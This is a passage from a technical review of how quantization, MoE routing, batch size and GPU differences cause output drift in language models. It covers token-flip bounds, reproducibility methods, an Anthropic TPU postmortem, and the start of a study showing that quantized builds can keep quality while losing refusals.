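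The bound for a head assumes that both computations start from the same query, keys and values, but errors in earlier layers have changed the query, and errors at earlier steps have changed the vectors the system stores as originals. To bound the drift of the whole model, an engineer would have to include each local bound in ηₗ in the layer-by-layer formula and multiply it by the constants of the later layers. The bound also doesn't cover rounding differences between Calver's attention program and the standard one. It doesn't cover weight quantization either, because both systems in the tests used 8-bit weights.

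Llama 3.1-8B has no experts, so these tests do not show how the method would work in a routed model. Attention weights change continuously with the scores, so the error bound stays valid even if the ranking of the blocks is wrong, and fallback can be rare. But the coverage calculation suggests that a router that checked its margin in the same way would fail the check on most selections.

### Wider margins and softer selection

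A designer could make a router less sensitive by widening its margins. But a top-k router with continuous scores can't have a positive margin everywhere if it uses more than one route, because any continuous path between two inputs with different routes crosses a tie. The designer can only make near-ties rare among the inputs the model receives. Multiplying every score by a constant doesn't help, because it multiplies both the margins and the score errors caused by errors in the router's input.

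Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà (2026), in *MoRE*, show how the size of a router limits its margins. A standard router compares an input of h numbers directly with M experts. MoRE first compresses the input to r numbers, which reduces the cost per token from about Mh operations to (M + h)r. Wong and colleagues scale the compressed inputs and the experts' vectors to a length of at most 1. They prove that a router that can select N different sets of experts, each with a margin of at least η for some input, must satisfy

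N ≤ (1 + 2/η)ʳ.

The proof is a counting argument. Two inputs that select different sets with margin η must be at least η apart after compression, and only a limited number of points that far apart fit inside a ball in r dimensions. For example, there are about 4.4 billion ways to select 8 of 64 experts. A router with r = 4 cannot reach all of them with a margin above 0.008. With r = 16, the limit rises to about 0.67. Compressing to too few dimensions therefore forces some margins to be small.

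Wong and colleagues also prove that good margins are possible. If r is at least a constant times k log(M + N), some router reaches every one of the N sets with a margin of order 1/√k. The proof constructs the router and one suitable input for each set, so it does not show that training would find such a router or that ordinary inputs would have wide margins. MoRE is designed to reduce the computation needed for routing, which allows more experts. With h = 2,048 and r = 16, a model can have about 128 times as many experts for the same computation. With that many experts, the scores would probably lie closer together, narrowing the margins.

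The other approach removes the jump itself. A router could give each selected expert a weight proportional to sᵢ − θ, where θ is the highest rejected score. At a tie, the last selected expert has a weight of zero, so replacing it changes nothing. If errors change each score by at most e, they change each difference sᵢ − θ by at most 2e, so the effect of a swap shrinks with the error. However, the chip still runs experts near the boundary in full, although they contribute almost nothing. A model could also give every expert a positive weight and run them all, which would multiply the expert computation in OLMoE by eight.

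Research has not yet settled whether such designs help after quantization. Gu cites Zasada and colleagues, who train continuous versions of routing but make no claims about quantization, and Huu and colleagues, who smooth the router's input but evaluate the method only on unquantized models. Any of these changes would produce a new reference model, and testers would have to repeat the safety tests on it. Even with the jumps removed, the output could still drift along a fixed route, and the bound on that drift is useful only if the layers' Lipschitz constants are close to 1.

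## How much drift changes a language model's token choices

Proven bounds rarely cover a whole language model, but an engineer can run the model before and after the change and measure how far the next-token probabilities have moved. In greedy decoding, the text changes only if a different token becomes the most probable, so readers can't tell from the drift alone how many tokens would change.

Felicio measured how drift relates to token flips in 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The alterations were quantizing the weights to between 3 and 8 bits, quantizing the KV cache, pruning (setting some weights to zero), removing whole layers, and adding random noise to the weights.

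### Two models on the same text

Like Gu, Felicio gave both models the same preceding text at every position, a method called teacher forcing. This text was either the original model's greedy answer or human-written text. If each model had generated its own answer, the preceding text would have differed after the first token flip, and the models' later probabilities would no longer have been comparable.

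At one position, let p(v) and q(v) be the probabilities that the original and altered models give to token v. Two common measures of drift, summed over all tokens, are

TV = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)| and KL = Σ p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v)).

Felicio averaged the total variation (TV) and the KL divergence (KL, in nats) over all positions in a text, and calculated the flip rate, the share of positions with a token flip.

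Total variation is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it lies between 0 and 1. KL divergence has no upper limit, and tokens with very low probabilities can dominate it. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, prefer total variation for these reasons.

Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and the altered model gives them 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10. Total variation is 0.03 and KL divergence is 0.0020 nats. If the shift doubles, the probabilities become 0.44, 0.46 and 0.10, and the second token overtakes the first. Total variation doubles to 0.06, but KL quadruples to 0.0080 nats.

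### Why flips grow with total variation and the square root of KL

Let a(v) be the change in the score of token v. The softmax takes the exponential of each score, so

q(v) = p(v) exp(a(v))/Z, where Z = Σ p(v) exp(a(v)).

Substituting this into the definition gives KL = ln Z − ā, where ā is the average of a(v), weighted by p(v). For small changes, ln Z is approximately ā plus half the variance of a. The two ā terms cancel, leaving

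KL ≈ ½ Var(a).

For total variation, q(v) − p(v) is approximately p(v)(a(v) − ā), so

TV ≈ ½ Σ p(v)|a(v) − ā|.

Doubling every score change therefore doubles total variation and quadruples KL, as in the example.

Whether a change in scores flips the chosen token depends on the gap g between the two highest scores. As with threshold tests, the flip rate depends on the density of cases near the boundary, here the density ρ of gaps near zero, per nat, and on the average size of the error, here the average size r̄ of the change in the gap. Only changes that narrow the gap can flip the token, and about half do, so the flip rate is about ρr̄/2. The rate is proportional to the size of the score changes, and therefore to total variation and the square root of KL.

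A simplified case also shows why the ratio of flips to total variation might be close to 1. If only two tokens compete and their logits differ by g, the leader's probability is σ(g) = 1/(1 + exp(−g)). A change of size r in this gap moves the probability by about r times the slope of σ at g, which is the total variation. If the density of gaps is ρ everywhere and the average size of the change is r̄, the average total variation is ρr̄ times the integral of the slope from zero to infinity. That integral is σ(∞) − σ(0) = ½, so the average is ρr̄/2, the same as the flip rate.

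In real text, unlike in this case, small gaps are more common than large ones, which raises the ratio of flips to total variation. Tokens outside the leading pair also change probability, which lowers the ratio. Felicio found that these effects largely cancel because both are stronger when a model spreads its probability over many tokens.

The measured ratio had a median of 1.05, and 95 per cent of the copies had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. Felicio obtained these values without fitting a constant. The ratio was lowest, at about 1.00, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and highest, at 1.21, on human-written text. A total variation of 0.02 therefore suggests that about 2 per cent of tokens flip.

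The square-root relation with KL also held approximately, with average fitted exponents between 0.48 and 0.53 across the five sets of text. An exact square root would give 0.5. The square root increasingly underestimates flips as KL rises above about 0.25 nats. Most models rounded to 4 bits had a KL below that level, but some reached 0.75 nats.

### Comparing drift across reports

The share of tokens that flip at a given KL divergence depends on the model and the text. Across 54 combinations of model and text, the flip rate divided by √KL ranged from 0.13 to 0.57. A KL of 0.01 nats could therefore mean that anywhere from 1.3 to 5.7 per cent of tokens flip.

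The main reason is that KL is averaged over tokens before the square root is taken. Suppose every token in one text has a KL of 0.01, while in another text 1 token in 25 has a KL of 0.25 and the rest have none. Both texts have an average KL of 0.01. A token's chance of flipping scales with the square root of its own KL. That square root averages 0.1 in the first text and 0.02 in the second, so the first has about five times as many flips.

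Drift is often uneven across tokens. On mathematics problems, *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports the largest KL at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which often open a new line of reasoning. Total variation is proportional to the score change at each token, so averaging it does not cause the distortion that averaging KL does.

To test whether reported drift is a reliable guide for choosing between two compressed models, Felicio took pairs whose flip rates differed by at least 10 per cent and counted how often the model with the lower reported drift had more flips.

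| Reports compared | Pairs that KL misorders | Pairs that total variation misorders |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL is therefore adequate for ranking compression methods within one experiment, but much less reliable for comparing results from separate reports.

### What total variation guarantees

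The ratio of 1.05 is a measurement, and an unusual quantizer could break it. Felicio also proved an inequality that holds for any alteration. Let the margin δ be the original model's highest probability minus its second highest, and let F(h) be the share of positions with a margin below h. Then, for every h above zero,

flip rate ≤ F(h) + 2TV/h.

The proof starts with a single position. Let i be the original model's first choice and j the altered model's, so that q(j) ≥ q(i). The margin is at most p(i) − p(j), and therefore

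δ ≤ [p(i) − q(i)] + [q(j) − p(j)].

The first bracket is how much probability i loses, and the second is how much j gains. Neither can exceed the total variation at that position, because total variation equals the total probability lost across all tokens, which is also the total gained. A flip therefore requires a total variation of at least δ/2, which is the margin rule applied to probabilities.

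Positions with margins below h make up a share F(h), and in the worst case all of them flip. Positions with margins of at least h can flip only where total variation is at least h/2. If total variation averages TV over the text, at most a share TV/(h/2) of positions can reach h/2, since a larger share would push the average above TV. Adding the two shares gives the inequality.

For example, suppose TV = 0.02, h = 0.2 and F(h) = 0.10. The guarantee is

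0.10 + 2 × 0.02/0.2 = 0.30,

or 30 per cent of tokens. The measured ratio predicts about 2.1 per cent, and its 95 per cent range gives 1.8 to 2.6 per cent. The close relation between drift and flips is an empirical finding, and the proved limit is more than ten times looser. Felicio's altered models reached a median of 16 per cent of the limit, and none exceeded it.

A better proof could not close most of this gap. Suppose the margins are evenly spread, so that F(h) = 0.5h up to h = 0.4. The best choice of h in Felicio's inequality gives a limit of 28 per cent. An alteration with the same average drift could flip 20 per cent of tokens by changing only the positions with margins below 0.4 and moving just enough probability at each to reverse the choice. Real compression methods spread their drift over many positions and raise margins about as often as they lower them, but the average total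 variation is not enough to tell whether a particular build does the same.

A limit on total variation at every position would be far more useful than an average. If an engineer could prove that total variation never exceeds 0.02, only tokens with margins of at most 0.04 could flip, and those make up 2 per cent of tokens in this example. Proving it would require a layer-by-layer bound, which grows too loose in a deep network.

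Total variation also gives a direct guarantee when the model samples its next token instead of always taking the most probable one. The probability that the token belongs to any chosen set changes by at most the total variation at that position. Qamar and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the original model begins a refusal with probability 0.90 after a prompt, and the total variation at that position is 0.02, the altered model begins one with probability between 0.88 and 0.92. Total variation averaged over a text does not give this guarantee for any one prompt.

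If an engineer measures total variation (TV) and F(h) on a test text, the flip-rate inequality limits the flips only on that text, and counting them directly takes no more work. To cover new text, the certificate must state a distribution of texts and allow for sampling error. Felicio recommends counting flips whenever both models are available, and using TV mainly to interpret published figures.

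### Predictions registered in advance

Felicio tested the findings twice, each time registering predictions before generating the data. The first test used Python code and eight of the original models. The ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 in all eight. The registered range was wide, from 0.76 to 1.29, so the narrow spread of the ratios is better evidence than the fact that they fell within that range. The square-root exponent also stayed within its registered range.

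Three further predictions, all about KL, each failed for at least half of the models. One required every compression method to stay within 5.5 per cent of a shared curve relating KL to flips. It failed for all eight models, in one case by 43 per cent. The test was strict, and only 38 per cent of the original combinations of model and text would have passed it. Still, the result means a conversion from KL to flips fitted on ordinary text may not work for code.

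The second test used three new models and included quantized builds running on real kernels, whereas most of the main study simulated the compression. Of 38 such builds and released quantized models, 37 had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. But Mistral-Nemo failed several criteria. Its median ratio on code was 0.905, below the registered minimum of 0.99, and only 58 per cent of its altered copies on code fell inside the expected range. Granite-3.3-8B narrowly missed the same minimum, at 0.987. A ratio below 1 means total variation overestimates the flips, which is safer than underestimating them, but these results show that an engineer cannot assume the same ratio for a new model.

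FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, remains untested because its kernel produced infinite or undefined scores in 10 of 12 runs, which the registered rules excluded as kernel failures. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) reports drift of about 0.011 in total variation for one Llama model in a custom 8-bit floating-point format, but does not report the flip rate for that format.

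A different experiment by Helcig and colleagues gives a partial outside check. They quantized Qwen3-8B to an average of 5.7 bits per weight and reported an "expected acceptance rate" of 99 per cent, which is 1 minus the average total variation. They describe this as the original and quantized models choosing the same token 99 per cent of the time, which applies when the two models' random samples are drawn so that they agree as often as possible. Under teacher forcing on 15 prompts, the first choice changed for 1.9 per cent of 6,531 tokens, nearly twice the 1 per cent that a total variation of 0.01 suggests. The comparison is not exact, because they measured total variation on the calibration text and changes in the first choice on other prompts.

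Felicio also checked two mixture-of-experts models, without registering predictions beforehand. Their ratios on the main texts were between 1.03 and 1.21, and forcing the compressed models to use the reference routes changed the ratio by a median of 1.5 per cent. Route flips therefore seem to add drift and token flips in similar proportions. The routers stayed in bf16, so this result does not cover quantized routers.

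The results cover drift between about 0.001 and 2 nats of KL. Changing the chip without quantizing the model may cause drift below that range. For the smallest modifications, most changes in token choice came from exact ties between bf16 scores, which the derivation leaves out.

### From token flips to changed answers

Teacher forcing on the reference model's own greedy answer can show whether the deployed build would write the same answer, which it does only if no token flips. At a flip rate of 2 per cent, a 20-token answer contains 0.4 flips on average, so at most 40 per cent of such answers can change. A 100-token answer contains two flips on average, so the same calculation gives no limit below 100 per cent. If flips were independent, about 87 per cent of 100-token answers would change.

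However, flips cluster instead of occurring independently. Felicio found this in speculative decoding, where a fast draft model proposes several tokens and a larger model checks them. Because the models' disagreements clustered, a calculation that assumed they were independent overestimated the share of accepted tokens for all 43 pairs of models. A confidence interval for the flip rate should therefore treat each prompt, not each token, as one observation.

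The study does not show what happens after the first flip, when the models continue from different text. Du and colleagues found that a single flip often changes the rest of an answer. Helcig and colleagues used teacher forcing, which restores the original token after every flip, so their test could not detect errors compounding through changed text. They found that flips were no more common late in a text than early on, and concluded that quantization errors do not compound.

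The number of changed tokens also doesn't determine whether the answers get worse. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) proposed counting answers that change between correct and incorrect, which it calls flips. Accuracy can stay the same even when many answers flip. When Qamar and colleagues quantized a 7-billion-parameter model to 4 bits, its accuracy on a set of two-choice questions went from 68.9 to 68.7 per cent, although 4.84 per cent of its answers flipped. Total variation for the token after the prompt was 0.56, far larger than the share of answers that flipped, partly because the benchmark only compares the likelihoods of two given answers.

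*Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how many answers change from whether the changes are improvements. If quantization switches c of N answers between right and wrong, and a fraction f of those changes are improvements, the model's score changes by c(2f − 1)/N. With 60 changes in 1,000 questions, the score stays the same if half are improvements and falls by 6 percentage points if none are. Among 17 quantized versions of a Qwen model that were close to the original, KL divergence had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the number of changes and 0.00 with the overall score.

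In a more extreme case from Felicio, two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B had the same KL divergence of 0.10 nats on GSM8K and nearly the same flip rate. The copy made by removing the smallest weights lost 33.3 percentage points of accuracy. The other, made with Wanda, which also considers the inputs each weight multiplies, gained 4.8 points. A certificate that limited only drift or token flips would treat these two models as equivalent.

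## The same weights on different chips and batch sizes

A model with the same weights and number format can produce different text when its server is busier, when it moves to another chip, or when different software runs it. The numerical differences are usually smaller than those from quantization. But they also affect the reference model, so its original test results may describe only one of several outputs it can give to the same prompt.

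### How other users' requests change an answer

A server processes requests from many users together in a batch to use the chip more efficiently. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes most of the variation in greedy decoding to changes in batch size.

When a language model generates text, it normally uses no operation in which each parallel core adds its result to a total as soon as it finishes. People often attribute differing outputs to such operations, because the order of addition varies from run to run. Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time.

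The order of the additions changes with the batch size. With a large batch, each core can compute complete sums for its share of the outputs. With a small batch, there may be too few outputs to keep every core busy, so the software splits each long sum between several cores and then adds the partial sums. It may also switch to a different hardware instruction that groups the additions differently.

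To show that batch size can change a result, Thinking Machines multiplied a row of 4,096 numbers by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed by up to 1,669. However, the inputs were unusually large. Each output is a sum of terms whose absolute values add up to about 2 billion, so the difference is less than a millionth of that total.

The server is deterministic in that the same set of requests always produces the same outputs. But a user doesn't control the other requests, so repeating a prompt can produce a different answer. In an MoE model, the number of tokens each expert processes also depends on where the routers send other users' tokens.

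A kernel is batch-invariant if it produces bit-for-bit the same result for each request at every batch size. For normalization and matrix multiplication, engineers can achieve this by dividing the work the same way for every batch, even if some cores sit idle. Attention is harder because it sums over all the earlier tokens and has to split long texts to run fast. Ordinary software chooses the number of pieces according to how busy the chip is, so it might split 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 in one batch and two pieces of 500 in another. Thinking Machines fixed the size of a piece instead, so with a size of 256, the same 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

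"Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference" reports an experiment that sent Qwen3-235B-A22B, an MoE model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, whose results for a given input don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The experiment does not show how much of the variation came from changes in expert routing.

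Operators can already use this method in vLLM, a widely used serving program, whose documentation page *Batch Invariance* describes it as a beta feature for certain Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips. The tested models include MoE models such as DeepSeek-V3 and some quantized builds. When several GPUs share a model, the feature also fixes the order in which they add their partial results. It does not yet do this for arrays whose size is not a multiple of 16 bytes, because the software may switch methods for those arrays as the batch size changes.

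### Accuracy across 12 server configurations

In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025), Yuan and colleagues measured how much such changes affect test scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding on every combination of two GPU types (A100 and L40S), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, across the 12 configurations for two of the models.

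| Model | Test | bf16 | fp16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME'24 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME'24 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |

AIME'24 is a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, so a standard deviation of 9.15 points is less than three problems. Twelve scores with that standard deviation must span at least 17.5 points, so the best and worst configurations differed by at least six problems.

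The figure is also about as large as one would expect from independent changes in the answers. If the model had a 50 per cent chance of solving each problem, the standard deviation would be 9.13 points. Many answers can change with little effect on the average score. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's score varied much less, although more than 90 per cent of its bf16 answers diverged in at least one configuration.

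The DeepSeek model writes thousands of reasoning tokens before it answers, so there are many points at which a token can flip. On AIME'24 in bf16, the length of its response to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,190 tokens across configurations. Its token probabilities varied more with four GPUs than with two, and more with small batches than with large ones.

Averaging over random samples reduces the variation between configurations. When the model sampled 16 answers to each AIME problem in bf16, its average accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six configurations. With 64 answers, the standard deviation was 0.37 in bf16 and 0.74 in FP32, so sampling noise probably matters more than the number format at that sample size.

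Running everything in FP32 nearly eliminates the divergence but doubles both memory use and running time compared with bf16. Yuan and colleagues therefore designed LayerCast, which stores the weights in bf16 and converts each weight matrix to FP32 just before using it. LayerCast uses 34 per cent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 per cent of answers diverged. The order of addition can still vary, but each rounding error is about 65,000 times smaller, so a different order rarely changes a token.

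### Token flips between three GPU generations

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared three Nvidia GPUs with different architectures, the A100, L40S and H100. They ran three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on four tests and counted the problems on which at least two GPUs produced different text. They also measured how much the gap between the two highest token scores changed from one GPU to another.

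| Computation | Problems with diverging text | Median shift in the score gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bf16 | 31–100% | 0.063 |
| LayerCast | 0–0.51% | 0.000018–0.000036 |
| ReproFuse, their own method | 0–0.08% | 0 between A100 and L40S, 0.0000079 against H100 |

The token-flip formula from the previous section explains most of these figures. The flip rate is half the density of gaps near zero multiplied by the average size of the shift, and Cooper and colleagues measured densities of 0.06 to 0.17 per nat. With a density of 0.1 and a shift of 0.063, about 0.3 per cent of tokens flip. If flips are independent, about 79 per cent of 500-token answers then diverge. With the same density and a shift of 0.000036, only 0.09 per cent of answers diverge. Using the full distributions of gaps and shifts, Cooper and colleagues predicted divergence rates that were typically 1.5 times the measured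 ones. Clustered flips would produce this kind of overestimate.

Because the density of gaps does not fall to zero as the gaps shrink, making the errors ten times smaller only makes flips ten times rarer. So more precision alone cannot guarantee that two chips agree on every token.

ReproFuse fixes the order of addition instead. Like LayerCast, it stores weights in bf16 and computes in FP32, but it splits each sum according to the shape of the matrices, regardless of the number of cores, and adds the partial sums in a fixed order. It also avoids automatic tuning, in which software times several kernels on the local chip and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran the same tuning search on all three GPUs, the resulting settings matched for only three of nine matrix shapes.

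ReproFuse also avoids tensor cores, Nvidia's fast units for matrix multiplication, because their internal rounding is undocumented. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a GPU adds the products 65,504, 0.001, −65,504 and 0.001. The exact sum is 0.002, but a chip loses the small terms if it combines them with 65,504 before the large terms cancel. The paper reports a result of 0.0020 on an A100 and 0 on an L40S. This example needs some caution, because the same paper finds that the tensor cores of these two generations accumulate products in the same way. The two also agreed in all nine tests by Cooper and colleagues, while the H100 differed from both.

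ReproFuse's exact guarantee covers the linear layers, which multiply activations by weight matrices and do most of the computation. It does not cover attention, normalization or the step that selects the next token. On each chip, ReproFuse also makes the linear layers' results independent of batch size for batches of up to 64. In all their tests, Cooper and colleagues found one problem on which the text still diverged. The H100's attention kernel produced slightly different results from the others in the first layer. The difference grew until two tokens had exactly equal scores on the H100, while the same tokens were 0.0000038 nats apart on the other GPUs. All three GPUs gave the same final answer.

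None of the three models has routers, which would probably be much more sensitive. Only about 1 per cent of token choices in these tests had a gap below 0.1 nats, compared with 62 to 79 per cent of the router margins Felicio measured. LayerCast's divergence rate of less than 1 per cent may therefore not hold for MoE models.

Cooper and colleagues also found divergence caused by the prompt rather than by arithmetic. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 includes the current date. When a set of runs continued past midnight, the text differed between GPUs on up to 37.6 per cent of problems that would otherwise have matched. A comparison of two builds has to hold the whole input fixed, including text that the software adds.

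### Route flips between two programs

Evidence on routers comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and developers adjust its weights to make good answers more likely. Developers often use one program to generate the answers and another to compute the adjustments. Both programs use the same weights, so they should assign the same probability to every token.

In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the expert selections of Qwen3-30B-A3B in two programs. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with SGLang, a serving program, then passed the same text through Megatron, a training program. About 10 per cent of expert selections flipped, meaning they differed between the programs. The average token had flips in about 6 of the model's 48 layers, and 94 per cent of tokens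 had a flip in at least one layer. If 10 per cent of selections had flipped independently, more than 99 per cent of tokens would have had at least one flip, so the flips were somewhat clustered.

Megatron then replayed SGLang's routes, using the experts that SGLang had selected but calculating their weights from its own router scores. This reduced the estimated KL divergence between the two programs from 0.00154 to 0.00075 nats and made tokens with large differences in probability about ten times rarer. The KL divergence was 0.00064 nats for Qwen3-8B, a model without experts, but this comparison is loose because the models differ in size and design. The replay is better evidence because it changes only the routes, which account for about half of the divergence.

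That is far more than the 2.7 per cent of the rise in loss that Sakthivel and colleagues attributed to routes after 4-bit quantization. The shares are not directly comparable because KL divergence and loss are different measures, but the contrast fits the earlier calculation that routing accounts for more of the change as the numerical errors get smaller.

In training, these small differences can build up. In one run without replay, more than 10 per cent of tokens eventually had probabilities that differed between the programs by over a factor of two, and the training collapsed. With replay, the share stayed below 1 in 10,000. Recording and replaying the routes slowed training by only 3.45 per cent. Errors cannot build up this way in a deployed model whose weights no longer change.

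Replay could also help an auditor reproduce an answer on another chip. If the operator had stored the selected experts with the answer, the auditor could run the model with the same experts and remove one source of disagreement between the chips. This would not certify answers to new prompts, because they have no recorded routes.

### A token-selection fault on Anthropic's TPUs

Moving a model to another chip can also expose software faults that have much larger effects than rounding. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025. Anthropic serves Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on each, a weaker goal than identical output. One fault sent some requests to the wrong type of server, and another occasionally inserted unsuitable tokens,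 such as Thai characters in English answers. The third affected how TPU servers selected the next token.

That problem began with a precision mismatch. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero (greedy decoding), and they added a workaround. The model computed its token probabilities in bf16, but part of the TPU works natively in FP32, and the compiler had converted some operations to FP32 to save time. Two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token could then disagree, and that token could be dropped from the candidates.

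As a simplified example, suppose the highest token probability is 0.5012, which bf16 rounds to 0.5. One operation finds the maximum in FP32 and returns 0.5012. A second keeps only tokens whose bf16 probability is at least that maximum. Since 0.5 is less than 0.5012, it discards the most probable token.

On 25 or 26 August 2025 (the postmortem gives both dates), Anthropic deployed new sampling code that fixed the mismatch. The engineers believed they had removed the root cause, so they also removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second fault.

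The second fault was in approximate top-k, which quickly finds the most probable tokens. By design, it may make mistakes among the least probable candidates. But the compiled TPU version sometimes returned completely wrong results, and only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The fault also depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

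Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the new code for that model on 4 September. After users reported similar problems with Opus 3, it withdrew the code there too on 12 September. The engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the code as a precaution. They then replaced approximate top-k with an exact version and standardised some other operations on FP32, which slightly reduced efficiency. They also worked with the compiler's developers on a fix.

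Anthropic's pre-release checks, which included benchmarks, safety evaluations and a trial on a small group of servers, did not detect the degradation. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the faults appeared. The three faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

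The margin rule would not have helped with the top-k fault, because the operation could return the wrong tokens however large the margin was. But engineers can test a selection step directly. Apart from ties, a list of scores has only one correct top-k, so they can compare the production kernel's output with that of a simple program at every batch size in use. Anthropic's engineers built a small test case that failed on TPUs and gave correct results on CPUs. The fault also depended on neighbouring operations, so engineers need to run these comparisons inside the complete serving program as well.

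### Identical bits as a certificate

If two builds produce identical bits for every input, they respond identically even to prompts nobody has tried, so an attack that fails on one fails on the other. But they also share every fault, so the certificate is only as useful as the tests of the reference model.

Current methods achieve equality across different ranges of hardware and with different amounts of overhead. RepOps, the last method in the table, is a library that makes different chips perform floating-point operations in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to settle disputes between companies that run the same model and report different results.

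| Method | What stays identical | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | The whole model at any batch size, on one chip type and software version | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 short answers |
| ReproFuse | Linear layers on three Nvidia architectures | Matrix multiplication 2.4 to 5.6 times slower than on tensor cores |
| RepOps | All operations in Llama models on different Nvidia GPUs | About 60% overhead for a model with 1 billion parameters |

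ReproFuse is still 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, which also avoids tensor cores.

Donaghy and colleagues later extended RepOps to ordinary processors and Apple chips, which required more than fixing the order of addition. Apple GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while Nvidia GPUs keep them by default, so RepOps sets them to zero on every chip. Different chips also generate different random numbers from the same seed, which matters when a model samples its tokens. RepOps calculates each number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence.

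An operator can avoid the slowdown if an auditor only needs to check past computations. Badash and colleagues worked out the rounding rules of tensor cores in three generations of Nvidia GPUs and reproduced them on an ordinary processor. Their program matched the GPU results bit for bit in tests with 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. The auditor has to know which GPU the operator used. This method can show that a matrix multiplication ran correctly, but it does not make two GPUs give the same answer.

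A bit-for-bit comparison covers only the sampled inputs, so a guarantee for all inputs has to come from how the kernels work. Cooper and colleagues argue that ReproFuse performs the same sequence of operations on every GPU and that the floating-point standard fixes the result of each one. The argument depends on every chip following the standard, the compiler preserving the sequence, and the software applying the declared settings. On all three GPUs, they had switched off TF32, a less precise tensor-core format, in the main software framework, but the setting did not apply to their custom kernels, which used TF32 unless each operation specified otherwise. A certificate therefore needs to name the software versions and include a check of the compiled kernels on each type of chip.

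Quantization generally breaks equality with the reference model because it changes the weights. Increasing the precision also breaks it. If testers examined a model in ordinary bf16 and the operator then served it with LayerCast or ReproFuse, the weights would be the same but the activations would differ. In both cases the engineer can't rely on equality and needs a proved bound or a statistical test.

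Bitwise equality can still reduce testing after quantization. Testers can examine one quantized build thoroughly and treat it as the new reference model. If its kernels give identical bits at every batch size and on every chip in use, the results apply to the whole fleet. Otherwise, testers have to sample different chips and server loads.

Testers also need to measure how often the original model's answers change between repeated runs. Cooper and colleagues compared greedy bf16 runs on a single GPU that differed only in their random seeds, which greedy decoding does not use. Changes in the batches still altered up to 25 per cent of the answers. If a quantized model changed 30 per cent of answers, most of those changes might have occurred without quantization.

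## Refusal tests on quantized models and what they can certify

A changed answer matters for safety if, for example, the model complies with a harmful request it used to refuse. Operators often check a quantized model's answer quality first, and may shorten or skip the safety tests if the quality is still good. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests whether good quality scores justify this shortcut.

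### Quality and refusals in 51 builds

Kadadekar tested six open models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters in up to nine formats each, for a total of 51 combinations. Six combinations were baselines, in fp16 or the highest precision available for that model. Another 34 used GGUF, the file format of the program llama.cpp, in versions from Q8_0 (about 8 bits per weight) down to Q2_K (about 2). The other 11 used AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights.

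Each build answered 735 prompts that tested response quality, such as requests for summaries, questions and coding tasks. The quality measures were BERTScore, which compares an answer's meaning with that of a reference answer; ROUGE-L, which measures how far the two share the same words in the same order; and a coherence score. Another 468 prompts tested truthfulness, social bias, refusal of harmful requests and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals.

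Kadadekar called a build a hidden danger if its quality fell by no more than 2 percentage points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. Nine builds met this definition. A tenth build, Mistral-7B in Q2_K, just missed it because its quality fell by 2.12 points.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
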